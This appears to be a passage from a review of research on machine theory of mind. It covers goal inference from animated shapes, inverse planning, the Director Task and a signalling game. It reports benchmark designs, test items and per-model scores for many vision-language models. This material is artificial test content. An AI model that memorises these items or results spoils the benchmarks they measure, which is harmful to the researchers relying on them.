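The human scores have weaknesses too. The five people who answered were members of the research team, and one had played the game. But in a separate check on 50 questions, their majority answer matched the game's record on 49. This is reassuring because a scriptwriter decides what happens in a game, which may not be what real people would do.

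Huang and colleagues score each question separately, but the recorded branches could support a stricter test. Researchers could show a model the scene in which the helicopter leaves and the one in which it stays, ask the same question about the character's state of mind after each, and give credit only if both answers are correct.

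## Inferring goals from moving shapes

Faces, voices and familiar objects in a video game clip can all hint at what a character wants. Psychologists have long used films of plain shapes to remove such hints. In the best-known one, which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, two triangles and a circle move about in a flat scene. Most viewers describe a story in which the large triangle is chasing the other two shapes, which want to get away. Viewers can base this story only on how the shapes move.

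Moving shapes are also useful for testing models because a circle has no gaze, so a model can't rely on the assumption that people want what they look at. A programmer can also generate thousands of scenes and change one thing at a time. However, a model may fail to recognise what is happening on the screen, even when the movement is human. People can read intentions and emotions from films that show a person only as dots at the joints, but in a preliminary test reported in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025), models often mistook the walkers for constellations or rotating lines.

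### What babies expect of a shape

In a 1995 study by György Gergely and colleagues, 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. The researchers then took the obstacle away. The infants were surprised when the small circle made its usual jump, but not when it went straight to the big circle. An infant who had learned only the movement would have expected the jump.

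The Baby Intuitions Benchmark of Gandhi and colleagues uses the same logic. Each episode has eight short films of a shape behaving consistently, followed by one of two endings. As in Amanda Woodward's study with the ball and the bear, the ending that ought to be surprising looks more like the earlier films. A system answers correctly if it rates the surprising ending as less likely than the other, so random guessing scores 50%.

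Gandhi and colleagues trained three small neural networks on thousands of simpler episodes. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attempt using a system that infers goals explicitly.

| What the system should expect | Three neural networks | Explicit goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps wanting the same object | 26–48% | 99.7% |
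| A new agent may want something else | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| An agent settles for the other object if it can't reach its favourite | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| An agent fetches a key only when a barrier is in the way | 67–80% | 98.5% |
| An agent takes a short route, unless it has been wasteful before | 83–89% | 96.0% |

Two of the networks tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was closer, regardless of which one the agent had chosen eight times before. The third had learned where the agent went instead of which object it chose, so it scored well below chance on the first task.

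Tan and colleagues' system had a large advantage because it received the exact position of everything in the scene and did not have to find the shapes in a picture. It also outperformed the infants in Stojnić and colleagues' study. Those 11-month-olds showed no effect on the second and third tasks, so a near-perfect score on this benchmark does not quite mean that a system thinks like an infant.

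### Working back from an action to a goal

The method behind that system is inverse planning. An observer assumes that agents weigh what they want against the effort of getting it, works out how likely the observed action would be under each possible goal, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(goal) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, and P(action) is the overall probability of the action across all the goals considered.

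Suppose an agent can fetch package A or package B, and B costs 2 units more effort to reach. The observer considers two equally likely hypotheses. Either B is worth 4 units more to the agent than A, or the two are worth the same. Agents sometimes make poor choices, so the observer uses a rule that makes the better option likely but not certain:

P(takes B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value difference − cost difference)))

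The agent takes B. If B is worth 4 more, the probability of that choice is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If the packages are worth the same, it is 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. The belief that B is worth more therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

If getting B had taken no more effort than getting A, the two probabilities would have been 0.98 and 0.50, and the belief would have risen only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.50) ≈ 0.66. An agent that doesn't care which package it gets would take B half the time, so the choice would be weak evidence of a preference.

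| Extra cost of reaching B | P(takes B) if B is worth 4 more | P(takes B) if they are worth the same | Belief that B is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (B is easier) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

A model that follows the rule "it wants what it took" would give the same answer in every row, so a researcher can tell it apart from inverse planning by changing only how far the agent has to travel. A model using a slightly better rule, "the further it went, the more it wanted it", would pass that test. To detect this, the researcher could put both packages behind the same long wall. The agent then has to go a long way for either one, so the distance it travels is not evidence of a preference, and the belief should return to 0.66.

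Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that ten-month-old infants infer how much an agent values a goal from how much effort the agent makes to reach it.

The calculation also depends on how sensible the agent is. Tan and colleagues multiply the difference in the exponent by an efficiency parameter, β, which is 1 in the example. At β = 0.25 the belief reaches only 0.62, and at β = 0 the agent acts at random, so the belief stays at 0.5. Their system estimates β from the agent's earlier behaviour. This fits the infant studies, in which babies who had watched an agent take pointless detours formed no expectations about what it would do next.

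An observer can combine evidence from several actions. Each high-effort trip to B multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, so two such trips bring the odds to 55 to 1, a probability of 0.98. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) expresses this as a sum of logarithms over the steps of a path, with a further term for the agent's beliefs. The observer can start inferring the goal before the agent reaches any destination. In a grid world from *MindZero* (2026), a person picks up one coloured block and heads towards another, and the model has to infer from part of the path which two blocks the person intends to join.

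Researchers can vary which actions are possible as well as how much effort they take. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compares language models with an exact Bayesian calculation on ten walks past restaurants, varying which restaurants are open. Walking past a Japanese restaurant suggests a dislike of it only if it was open. The astronaut pictures that GPT-4V failed on required the same kind of reasoning, applied to terrain.

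### Two agents in a world with physics

With two agents, the observer also has to consider what each wants for the other. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, generated 500 animations of this kind, each 10 to 25 seconds long. Two trapezoids move among walls, loose circles and four coloured squares called landmarks. They differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. A planning program chooses their actions so as to earn as much as possible of this reward:

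reward = (1 − |α|) × progress on own goal + α × progress on the other's goal − effort

If α is 0, the agent pursues its own goal. If α is 1, it adopts the other agent's goal and helps, and if α is −1, it benefits from the other's failure and so hinders it. No particular movement counts as helping. In one animation, the green agent is too large to pass a barrier, so the red agent brings a circle round to the green agent's side and they carry it to a landmark together.

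The program gave each agent a goal, so the researchers know the right answers and don't have to rely on annotators.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 100 of the animations to 200 people, with 20 people judging each one. Participants chose among 36 possible goals for each agent and judged whether the pair were friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average they got 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations right, compared with about 3% and 33% for random guessing.

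The researchers compared these judgements with four systems:

- SIMPLE does inverse planning with a physics engine. It proposes goals, relations and strengths, simulates what would follow, and keeps the proposals whose simulated paths come closest to the real ones.
- A cruder planner also infers goals, but only from facts such as "red is touching the circle", with no forces or weights.
- SocialGNN is a neural network trained on other PHASE animations. It represents agents and objects as linked points and learns which patterns go with which labels.
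- Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model from 2025, received a description of the world and the full list of goals. It had to give probabilities for ten goals per agent and for the three relations.

SIMPLE was the most accurate of the four systems on both tasks. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's on relations, or on goals in three of the four kinds of scene. The other systems did much worse on goals than on relations. The researchers also measured how closely each system's probabilities matched the distribution of people's answers.

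| | Correlation on goals | Correlation on relations |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people with the other half | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SIMPLE | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SocialGNN and the cruder planner | below 0.6 | below 0.6 |

The most revealing scenes were those in which both agents wanted the same circle, but for different landmarks. They often end in a tug-of-war, with both agents attached to the circle and moving along with it, much as they would if they were carrying it together. SocialGNN often took the agents for collaborators and got none of the relations right in these scenes. SIMPLE got 91%, because its simulations of two agents pulling the same way did not produce such jerky movement. It did less well on the goals, with 59% against 76% for people. (The percentages fit a set of only 11 such scenes, so they are rough.)

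Ying and colleagues conclude that social perception is more than visual pattern matching, and that people understand such scenes by mentally running something like SIMPLE. But SIMPLE has two advantages over Gemini. It runs the same kind of simulator that produced the animations, with a planner of the same design, so its assumptions about how the agents behave are already correct. It also receives the exact paths of all the shapes, while Gemini has to find them in a video. SIMPLE's accuracy shows that the paths contain enough information to identify most of the goals, but not that people extract this information in the same way.

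The correlations are better evidence about people, since SIMPLE tended to be unsure where people were. But the low correlations of the other three systems add little to the finding about accuracy, because a system that often chooses the wrong goal will correlate poorly with people who mostly choose the right one. Earlier work that Malik, Shu and colleagues summarise in a conference abstract found that SocialGNN and SIMPLE each explained part of people's judgements that the other did not. People may well use both visual patterns and something like planning.

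Ying and colleagues accept that SIMPLE is probably too slow to be how people infer goals, since it needs many simulations to interpret a few seconds of film. They suggest training a fast network to reproduce its conclusions, and think people may have similar shortcuts. If they are right, the contrast between inference and pattern matching is less sharp, because such a network would recognise patterns but reach the same answers as inverse planning.

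### Triangles that coax and mock

In PHASE, a model chooses from a list of goals. Viewers of another set of films, by Uta Frith, Francesca Happé and colleagues, must describe what is happening in their own words. In some of these films, two triangles persuade, mock or deceive each other. In one, a large triangle coaxes a small one out of a box. In others, one triangle only chases or follows the other, or both drift at random.

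In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, which also tests whether models allow for what another viewer can see, Kejia Zhang and colleagues gave twelve of these clips, four of each type, to nine models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. The prompt asked what happens in the animation and did not mention mental states. Three smaller models graded each description on two scales that psychologists devised for people. The first, from 0 to 5, measures how much intention the description attributes to the triangles, and the second, from 0 to 3, measures how well it fits the clip's script. The human averages come from a 2002 study by Fulvia Castelli and colleagues.

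| Clips of persuading, mocking and deceiving | Intention (0–5) | Fit with the script (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
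| Grok 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Every model scored below non-autistic adults on both scales. The models' average was 2.31 for intention and 0.94 for fit. Zhang and colleagues treat each pair of scores as a point and measure the distance between points:

distance to non-autistic adults = √((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) ≈ 2.13

The distance to autistic adults is 0.73, so the models are about 2.9 times closer to that group. The abstract rounds this up to "more than three times". On the chasing and drifting clips, the models' average was closer to non-autistic adults.

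Zhang and colleagues stress that this is a comparison with published averages and not a diagnosis. Similar scores don't imply similar thinking, and individual models differed widely from the models' average. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 scored above autistic adults on both scales, while Grok 4.3 hardly mentioned intentions. Each model's score comes from only four clips, so the order of the top few means little.

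### Sixteen stills in place of a film

The people in the 2002 study watched films, whereas the models received one image per clip, containing 16 small stills numbered in order in a four-by-four grid. The clips last about 20 seconds, so the stills are more than a second apart, and a nudge or a quick retreat could easily fall between two of them.

To choose this format, the researchers had compared several ways of showing the clips against real video, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that is not among the nine. The scores for its descriptions of the grid were 86% similar to those for the video, but the check used only three clips. The same grid at a higher resolution was only 48% similar. A sharper picture should hardly be worse, so the measure may be unreliable. Showing the grids to people would be a useful control. If they also found little coaxing or mocking in 16 stills, much of the gap would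 come from the format.

Further checks suggest that the models got only limited information from the order of the stills. When the stills were numbered, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the persuading clips, less to the chasing clips and the least to the drifting ones, but none did when the numbers were missing. Even with numbers, the average intention score for the persuading clips rose only from 2.25 to 2.31.

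Zhang and colleagues also gave four of the models the stills in reverse order and then a single still from the middle of each clip.

| Average intention score, four models | Persuading, mocking, deceiving | Chasing, following | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen stills in order | 2.65 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| Sixteen stills reversed | 2.56 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| One still | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.48 |

Reversing the order made almost no difference, even for the persuading clips, whose descriptions scored 1.08 for fit to the script before the reversal and 1.06 after. A film of one triangle coaxing another out of a box should look like a different event when played backwards. Either the descriptions were general enough to suit both versions, or the models made little use of the order.

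With only one still per clip, the models reached about three quarters of their intention score on the persuading clips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the look of the scene may account for much of what the models wrote. This is plausible, but the models attributed as much intention to chasing as to persuading when given one still, and separated the two only when given 16. They therefore used the changes from one still to the next, though not the direction of those changes. These checks used one run per clip instead of three, so small differences don't mean much.

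### Models as graders

The graders were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an older Qwen model. The researchers first tested them on 14 examples from the psychologists' papers, and all three scored every example within half a point of the expected score. But the examples had been in print for over twenty years, so the graders may have seen them in training. The examples were also written by or for people, and the researchers never compared the graders with human raters on the nine models' descriptions.

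An early version of the grading prompt included the score people typically got on each clip, which pulled the graders' scores towards the human average. When the researchers removed that line, the models' intention score fell from 2.46 to 2.31. Excluding cases where the grader and the model it was grading came from the same company did not change the median scores.

Harsh grading could explain the whole gap only if the graders scored answers about two points too low on a five-point scale, which seems unlikely after those checks. The open-ended question is a bigger worry, because a model that writes "the small triangle moves towards the large one and then away" may be unable to recognise coaxing, or may have taken "what happens" literally. Asking it next what the small triangle wanted would help to distinguish these explanations.

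### Missing inference or weak motion perception

Current models had trouble with both sets of shapes. In both cases, the models may not infer goals from movement, or they may not perceive the movement well enough to infer anything from it.

There is good evidence that these models have serious problems with perception. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed video models a single object moving left, right, up or down on a plain background. Most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 53.5%. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested models on six kinds of camera movement. People got 98% right. The best of the eight models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did poorly on PHASE. It scored 24.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A fixed view of trapezoids is an easier case, but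 a model that can't tell which way things are moving is unlikely to recognise a tug-of-war.

A gap in physical knowledge could have the same effect. Ying and colleagues think it partly explains Gemini's results, because a viewer who doesn't expect heavy things to be hard to push won't notice that an agent is struggling. In *IntPhys 2*, most models did no better than chance at telling possible from impossible events in simulated scenes, while people were almost perfect.

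Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activity of LLaVA-Video, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The probe recovered the direction of movement with 99.8% accuracy from the vision encoder and about 95% from the point where the model produces its answer, but the model answered correctly only 27.6% of the time. It encoded the direction but did not connect it with the right option, so "perception" may not be quite the right word for what goes wrong. After training on 100,000 simple synthetic videos, the model scored 99.7% on new videos of the same kind, though it did less well with real objects and backgrounds. This failure, at least, therefore came largely from a lack of relevant training. Lee and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's original training set depend on direction.

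The cruder planner in the PHASE study is built to infer goals, not to match patterns in captions. Yet it identified only 35% of goals in the simplest scenes, where the two agents ignore each other, because its description of the physical events was too coarse. A system can therefore score low on PHASE even if it works entirely by inferring goals.

The triangle results give some evidence for the opposing view. The nine models described chasing and following fairly well from the same kind of grid, with an average fit of 1.98 out of 3, so they could make out some of the movement. They did worse when the movement implied something about a mind, as in coaxing. But coaxing also involves subtler movements than chasing, so both the picture and the inference were harder.

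Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the paths as a list of coordinates, which is close to what SIMPLE receives. If Gemini then identified the goals, its trouble with the video would be in perceiving the movements. Giving GPT-4o a correct description of the actions hardly helped it with Shi and colleagues' household scenes, but that model is now old, and a list of such actions is easier to read than hundreds of coordinates. Simple control questions, such as which agent touched the circle first, would also help.

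Newer models still have trouble with movement. On the test by Guo and colleagues, which uses real scenes, 23 of 25 models did worse on video than on still pictures, by 7.3 points on average. Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of all failures to overlooking or misreading what was visible, and 41% to failing to infer what was not visible. On questions about what would happen next, models failed mainly because they misjudged which way something was facing. The two strongest OpenAI models had less trouble with video. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6% on stills and 51.1% on video, and GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better on video than on stills. Neither model was tested in the PHASE or triangle studies. The PHASE animations have been public since 2021, so testing these models would require new animations, which the simulator can produce in any number.

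## Reporting what someone sees and acting on it

Understanding what other people can see or want is useful mostly because it affects what we do. A model might answer every question about another person's view correctly and still hand that person the wrong object. Similarly, in Majumdar and colleagues' test with gates and levers, two models could tell which helper knew that the traveller was through but gave every helper the same advice. The best-known test of whether someone acts on another person's view is the Director Task, which psychologists designed for people.

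### The hidden candle

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), a volunteer and a "director" sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots. The director told the volunteer which objects to move. Some slots had closed backs, so only the volunteer could see what was in them. In one scene, the volunteer sees three candles, the smallest in a slot hidden from the director, and the director asks for "the small candle". He must mean the smaller of the two he can see. A volunteer who takes the smallest of the three makes an egocentric error.

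The 20 volunteers reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials. They corrected themselves in about a quarter of these cases and moved the wrong object in the rest (17% of trials). When a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle, nobody reached for it. Even volunteers who chose correctly were slower to settle on an object when a hidden one also fitted the description. In a second experiment, 40 people put the objects into the closed slots themselves and still reached for them in 20% of trials.

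These people evidently knew what the director could see but had difficulty using that knowledge. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, gave students a computer version of the task. Students who heard only the standard instructions, which said that the director did not know about the hidden objects and could not ask for them, made egocentric errors in 56% of trials. Students who also heard one worked example made such errors in 5%. A further experiment suggested that the example helped by explaining which object the director must mean. Warning people against using their own view made no significant difference.

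*The influence of prosocial priming on visual perspective taking and automatic imitation* found that published accuracies for adults range from 54% to 88% across studies, and mentions doubts about whether the task requires any reasoning about minds. A participant could ignore the closed slots instead. People don't seem to adopt that rule unprompted, though a model might. In *Error rate on the director's task*, people made egocentric errors in 15.8% of trials when following a director but in 3.1% when following a plain rule.

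Working out how things look from where someone stands is harder than working out which objects they can see. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed older OpenAI models a person seen from above with a letter or digit on either side. o3 correctly said what the person saw on a given side 77% of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but only 31% of the time when the person faced roughly the opposite way. The same group ran a Director Task and found similar patterns with pictures and with text diagrams, so difficulty reading images does not fully explain the errors. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 103 models how a string of characters would look from the other side. Most did worse than chance, and about three quarters of their errors gave the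 string as it appeared from the camera's position.

### Nine models and twelve scenes

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, which tested models on the animated triangles, also included a Director Task. Kejia Zhang and colleagues replaced the grid with a computer-drawn table holding three blocks of different sizes, each with its own letter and colour. A partition hides one block from a director on the far side. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says to move "the largest block", the right answer is the medium one.

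Each model received three separate prompts per scene: a question about which blocks the director could see, a question about which block to move, and both questions together in that order.

| Scenes correct, out of 12 | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after a question about what the director sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
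| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 71% | 12% | 59% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct moves in the middle column. Across all nine models, 78% of the answers in that column named the block the director could not see.

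To check that the models could see the blocks and follow the instruction, the researchers removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table. Each of the seven retested models then chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. Adding a fourth block made little difference to the error rate, so the models were probably not just losing track of too many objects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models know the director's view but don't use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons for such a gap. The model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unless prompted, or may represent the other person's view without connecting it to its choice of action. The improvement from 12% to 59% fits the idea that many models need a prompt, though GPT-5.4 didn't improve at all.

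The researchers also compare models with people by subtracting the share of correct moves from the share of correct reports. The average gap is 59 percentage points for the models, compared with about 44 for adults in earlier studies and 59 to 72 for children and teenagers. The gap is a poor measure because a model can have a small one by doing badly on both questions. Kimi K2.6's gap of 42 points is close to the adults', but it got fewer than half the reports right and never moved the right block. For this reason, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which uses a similar subtraction for written stories, gives both accuracies alongside the gap.

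### When the question changes the answer

Three of the four researchers behind that study then helped to put its interpretation to the test. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, point out that many tests ask a model to report someone's view and then to act, and take it for granted that the first question leaves the second answer unchanged. (This is a different group from the Guo and colleagues who tested models on why people run after buses.)

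They made 160 scenes with three or four numbered blocks, in which the partition always hides the largest block from the director. In the prompt, they explain when the director can see a block and add that the model can see all of them. They ask which blocks the director can see, then say that the director tells the model to "move the largest block" and ask which number the model will move. A second version leaves out only the question about the director's view. Each model answered each version five times per scene, giving 800 replies per version.

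| Replies that chose the hidden block | Asked only which block to move | Also asked what the director sees | Asked both, and told what the director knows and refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
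| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |

Asking what the director sees made the six GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, and Qwen 17 points more often. The question had no detectable effect on Grok or Muse Glimmer. The GPT models correctly reported the director's view in about nine out of ten replies. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most extreme case, moving the right block 91% of the time without the question and 6% of the time with it. When asked, it correctly listed what the director could see and then chose the block missing from its own list in about 83% of its replies. A researcher who had only the replies to the version with the question would conclude that Terra cannot act on another person's view.

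GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies. The researchers never tested it without the question, so its result can't show whether asking affects it, but there is hardly any error left to explain. (It may have made other mistakes, such as choosing a smaller visible block.)

### Other explanations for the effect

Guo and colleagues tested several other ways the question might have raised the error rate. Most of these checks used three to five of the GPT models.

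| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra question would do it | Ask how many blocks there are instead | Hidden-block choices changed by at most 5 points |
| The question draws attention to the hidden block | Ask which block the director means, instead of which one the model will move | The question about the director's view added at most 4 points |
| Having the director's view in the prompt is enough | State which blocks the director can see instead of asking | Asking raised hidden-block choices by 28 to 87 points more than stating did |
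| The model must write its report before choosing | Ask about the director's view after the request | Hidden-block choices still rose by 19 to 63 points |
| The model takes "largest" to mean the largest number | Use only scenes where the hidden block doesn't have the largest number | Hidden-block choices still rose by 12 to 87 points |
| The model works out the director's view less well when it has to move a block | Compare its reports when asked what the director means and what it will move | Accuracy was about the same |

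The models might also have chosen the hidden block because they assumed the director knew about it without being able to see it now, for instance from having walked round the table earlier. The researchers tested this by asking which blocks the director *knew* were there, but could only partly rule it out. Three models still chose the hidden block in 36–47% of the replies that didn't list it among the blocks the director knew about, so this assumption can't explain their choices. The other three did so in at most 5% of such replies, so the assumption could still explain theirs.

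### Two ways to read a request

Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that the question changes how the model understands the request. They compare this to a finding from survey research. People asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer, because they have already covered it. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may take the next question to be about its own view.

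Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning gives some direct evidence of how it chose a block, though written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer. The model took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of replies when it was first asked about the director's view, and in 12% without that question. When it chose the hidden block after being asked, it nearly always wrote that the director couldn't see that block. Without the question, more than half of its hidden-block choices came with reasoning that wrongly treated the block as visible to the director. The same wrong move could therefore come from misjudging the director's view or from knowingly ignoring it. GPT-6 Astra classified the reasoning. Two people checked a sample of 36 classifications, and one agreed with all 36 and the other with 34.

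The GPT models don't show their reasoning, so the researchers reworded the request. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered hidden-block choices by 12 to 76 points. Asking the model which number was on the block it would move raised hidden-block choices in four of the six models. Both results fit the explanation, though GPT-6 Luna still chose the hidden block 63% of the time when asked what the director wanted.

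Finally, the researchers added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the blocks out of the director's sight and is referring only to the visible ones. Fewer than 1% of replies then reported the director's view correctly but chose the hidden block, and asking about that view no longer made much difference. On some models, either half of the sentence alone was less effective. The six GPT models still moved the right block in only 53–96% of replies, and most of their errors were choosing a visible block with a larger number painted on it. One model improved by 13 points when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence about how the picture was made, so a change in wording can help without clarifying the request.

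The added sentence arguably gives away the answer, because the listener in the Director Task is supposed to work out that people don't ask for things they don't know about. Pi and colleagues' hint about the see-through container had the same weakness. This is a fair objection to treating the last column of the table as evidence of ability, but it doesn't apply to the first column, where five of the GPT models avoided the hidden block in more than 93% of replies without any such hint.

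The added sentence also resembles what Wang and Ciranova's students heard in their standard instructions, who still made egocentric errors in more than half the trials. The comparison is rough, because the students had four seconds to respond and the set-ups differ in other ways, but it suggests that a model can fail this task and still do no worse than people.

### What a correct report and a wrong move can establish

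When a model correctly reports what the director sees but then makes the wrong move, it may have taken the request to move something as referring to its own view. This pattern is therefore no longer good evidence that the model identified the director's view but failed to use it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know what the model does without the question about the director, and whether the request has more than one reading. The wrong move may be a failure of performance, rather than competence, caused by the test itself.

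*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about inferring one answer from the other. When agents in a grid changed their preferred action, the correctness of their reports about the current situation changed in only about 2% of cases. The reports described the grid, not anyone's mind, but the result shows that a model's choices can change while its reports stay the same.

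The criticism applies less directly to the 12% in the earlier study, because Zhang and colleagues asked about the director's view and about the move in separate prompts. The first question therefore can't have caused those wrong moves. The models may still have misread the request, and the controls can't show whether they did. With the partition gone, or with the director on the model's side, the largest block in the model's view is also the right answer, so both readings lead to the same choice. A version that spelled out what the director's words referred to would have been more informative.

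The two studies also found opposite effects of asking about the director's view before the move. In the earlier study, the question raised the share of correct moves from 12% to 59%, while in the later one it lowered the share for seven of the nine models tested with and without it. Both studies tested GPT-5.5. With the question, its correct moves rose from 0 to 10 out of 12 in the earlier study but fell from 93% to 80% in the later one.

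Guo and colleagues list differences in the labels on the blocks, the form of the answers, the scenes and the wording, and say that their data can't identify which one matters. Reasoning may also matter. Zhang and colleagues say the poor results came from models that did not reason step by step, whereas every model in the later study reasoned before answering. Asking about the director's view could help a model that hasn't worked it out, but it would add less for a model that would have done so anyway, and might only confuse the request. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could by running both sets of prompts with reasoning switched on and off.

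### Signalling to a partner

In the Director Task, a model only has to name a block. *Belief Without Behavior* tests whether models can influence another player through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. One player, Marie, knows which of two boxes holds a treasure that the other player has to find. Depending on the instructions, Marie tries to help or mislead the other player. The players move, turn and change expression over ten rounds, and they also speak in every third round. The box that the second player has come closest to then opens.

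Tonglin Yan and colleagues ran 200 games for each system. (They give the number of systems as 13 in one place and 16 in another, apparently because of retrained versions.) The vision-language models were all small open models with at most 15 billion parameters. Before retraining, none produced the intended outcome significantly more than half the time under any set of instructions. A system the researchers had built with an explicit module for reasoning about the other player's beliefs produced that outcome in 70–92% of games, so the game is at least playable.

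The models failed in different ways. In most games with the two LLaVA models and the smallest Qwen model, neither box opened because the second player did not get closer to one than the other. The 8-billion-parameter MiniCPM made plenty of facial expressions but hardly moved towards the right box. When it was supposed to help, the 14-billion-parameter InternVL signalled clearly by walking and looking towards the treasure, but the second player's choices were almost unrelated to these signals. In one game with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Marie correctly said that the treasure was in the light box. The other player acknowledged this and then took its only step towards the dark one.

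Telling Marie to consider the other player's beliefs did not reliably change the models' signals. When the researchers retrained two InternVL models on moves from their own system, the models became less successful at helping and somewhat better at misleading.

When the researchers blanked out its view of the room, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL gave more accurate signals when helping, while MiniCPM's signals stayed much the same. In one condition, InternVL's movement score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 and its gaze score from 0.12 to 0.54, on a scale from −1 (always towards the wrong box) to 1 (always towards the right one). Yan and colleagues suggest that the picture distracts the model. That is possible, but the picture may also have added little except the chance of misreading it, because a model could play Marie from the prompt's text alone. The text listed the positions of the players and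 boxes, along with which box Marie preferred.

This makes the title's contrast between belief and behaviour hard to assess. Marie doesn't have to work out where the treasure is, and the main scores don't measure whether either player understands what the other believes. A model that can't steer a figure across a room would fail even if it understood the other player perfectly. A control game in which a player only had to walk to a named box would show how much of the failure comes from poor steering. No people played the game, so it isn't clear how well people would read Marie's signals.

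## What the models' internal activity shows

A model that gives a helper the wrong advice about a gate may have no record of what the helper saw, or it may have one but not use it in the advice. A final answer gives only a limited view of what a model represents, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) notes, so some researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

Researchers need full access to a model to study its internal activity, and companies don't give outsiders that access to their leading models. Most of the work is on small open models, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-6 Astra or the current Claude models.

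### Reading out a belief

A language model processes its input in layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the input to later ones, for example from a character's name to a question about her. LLaVA-NeXT-Video has 32 layers with 32 heads each. At each position, every head produces a list of 128 numbers.

To find out whether a head's output contains information about a belief, researchers collect it for many stories and train a probe on it, usually a logistic regression:

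P(label is "true") = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b)), where θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈

Here x is the head's output. Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b until the probabilities fit the known labels, but it doesn't change the language model. The researchers then test the probe on stories they held back. Adding a positive multiple of θ to x raises the probability the probe gives to the label "true", so the weights also define a direction.

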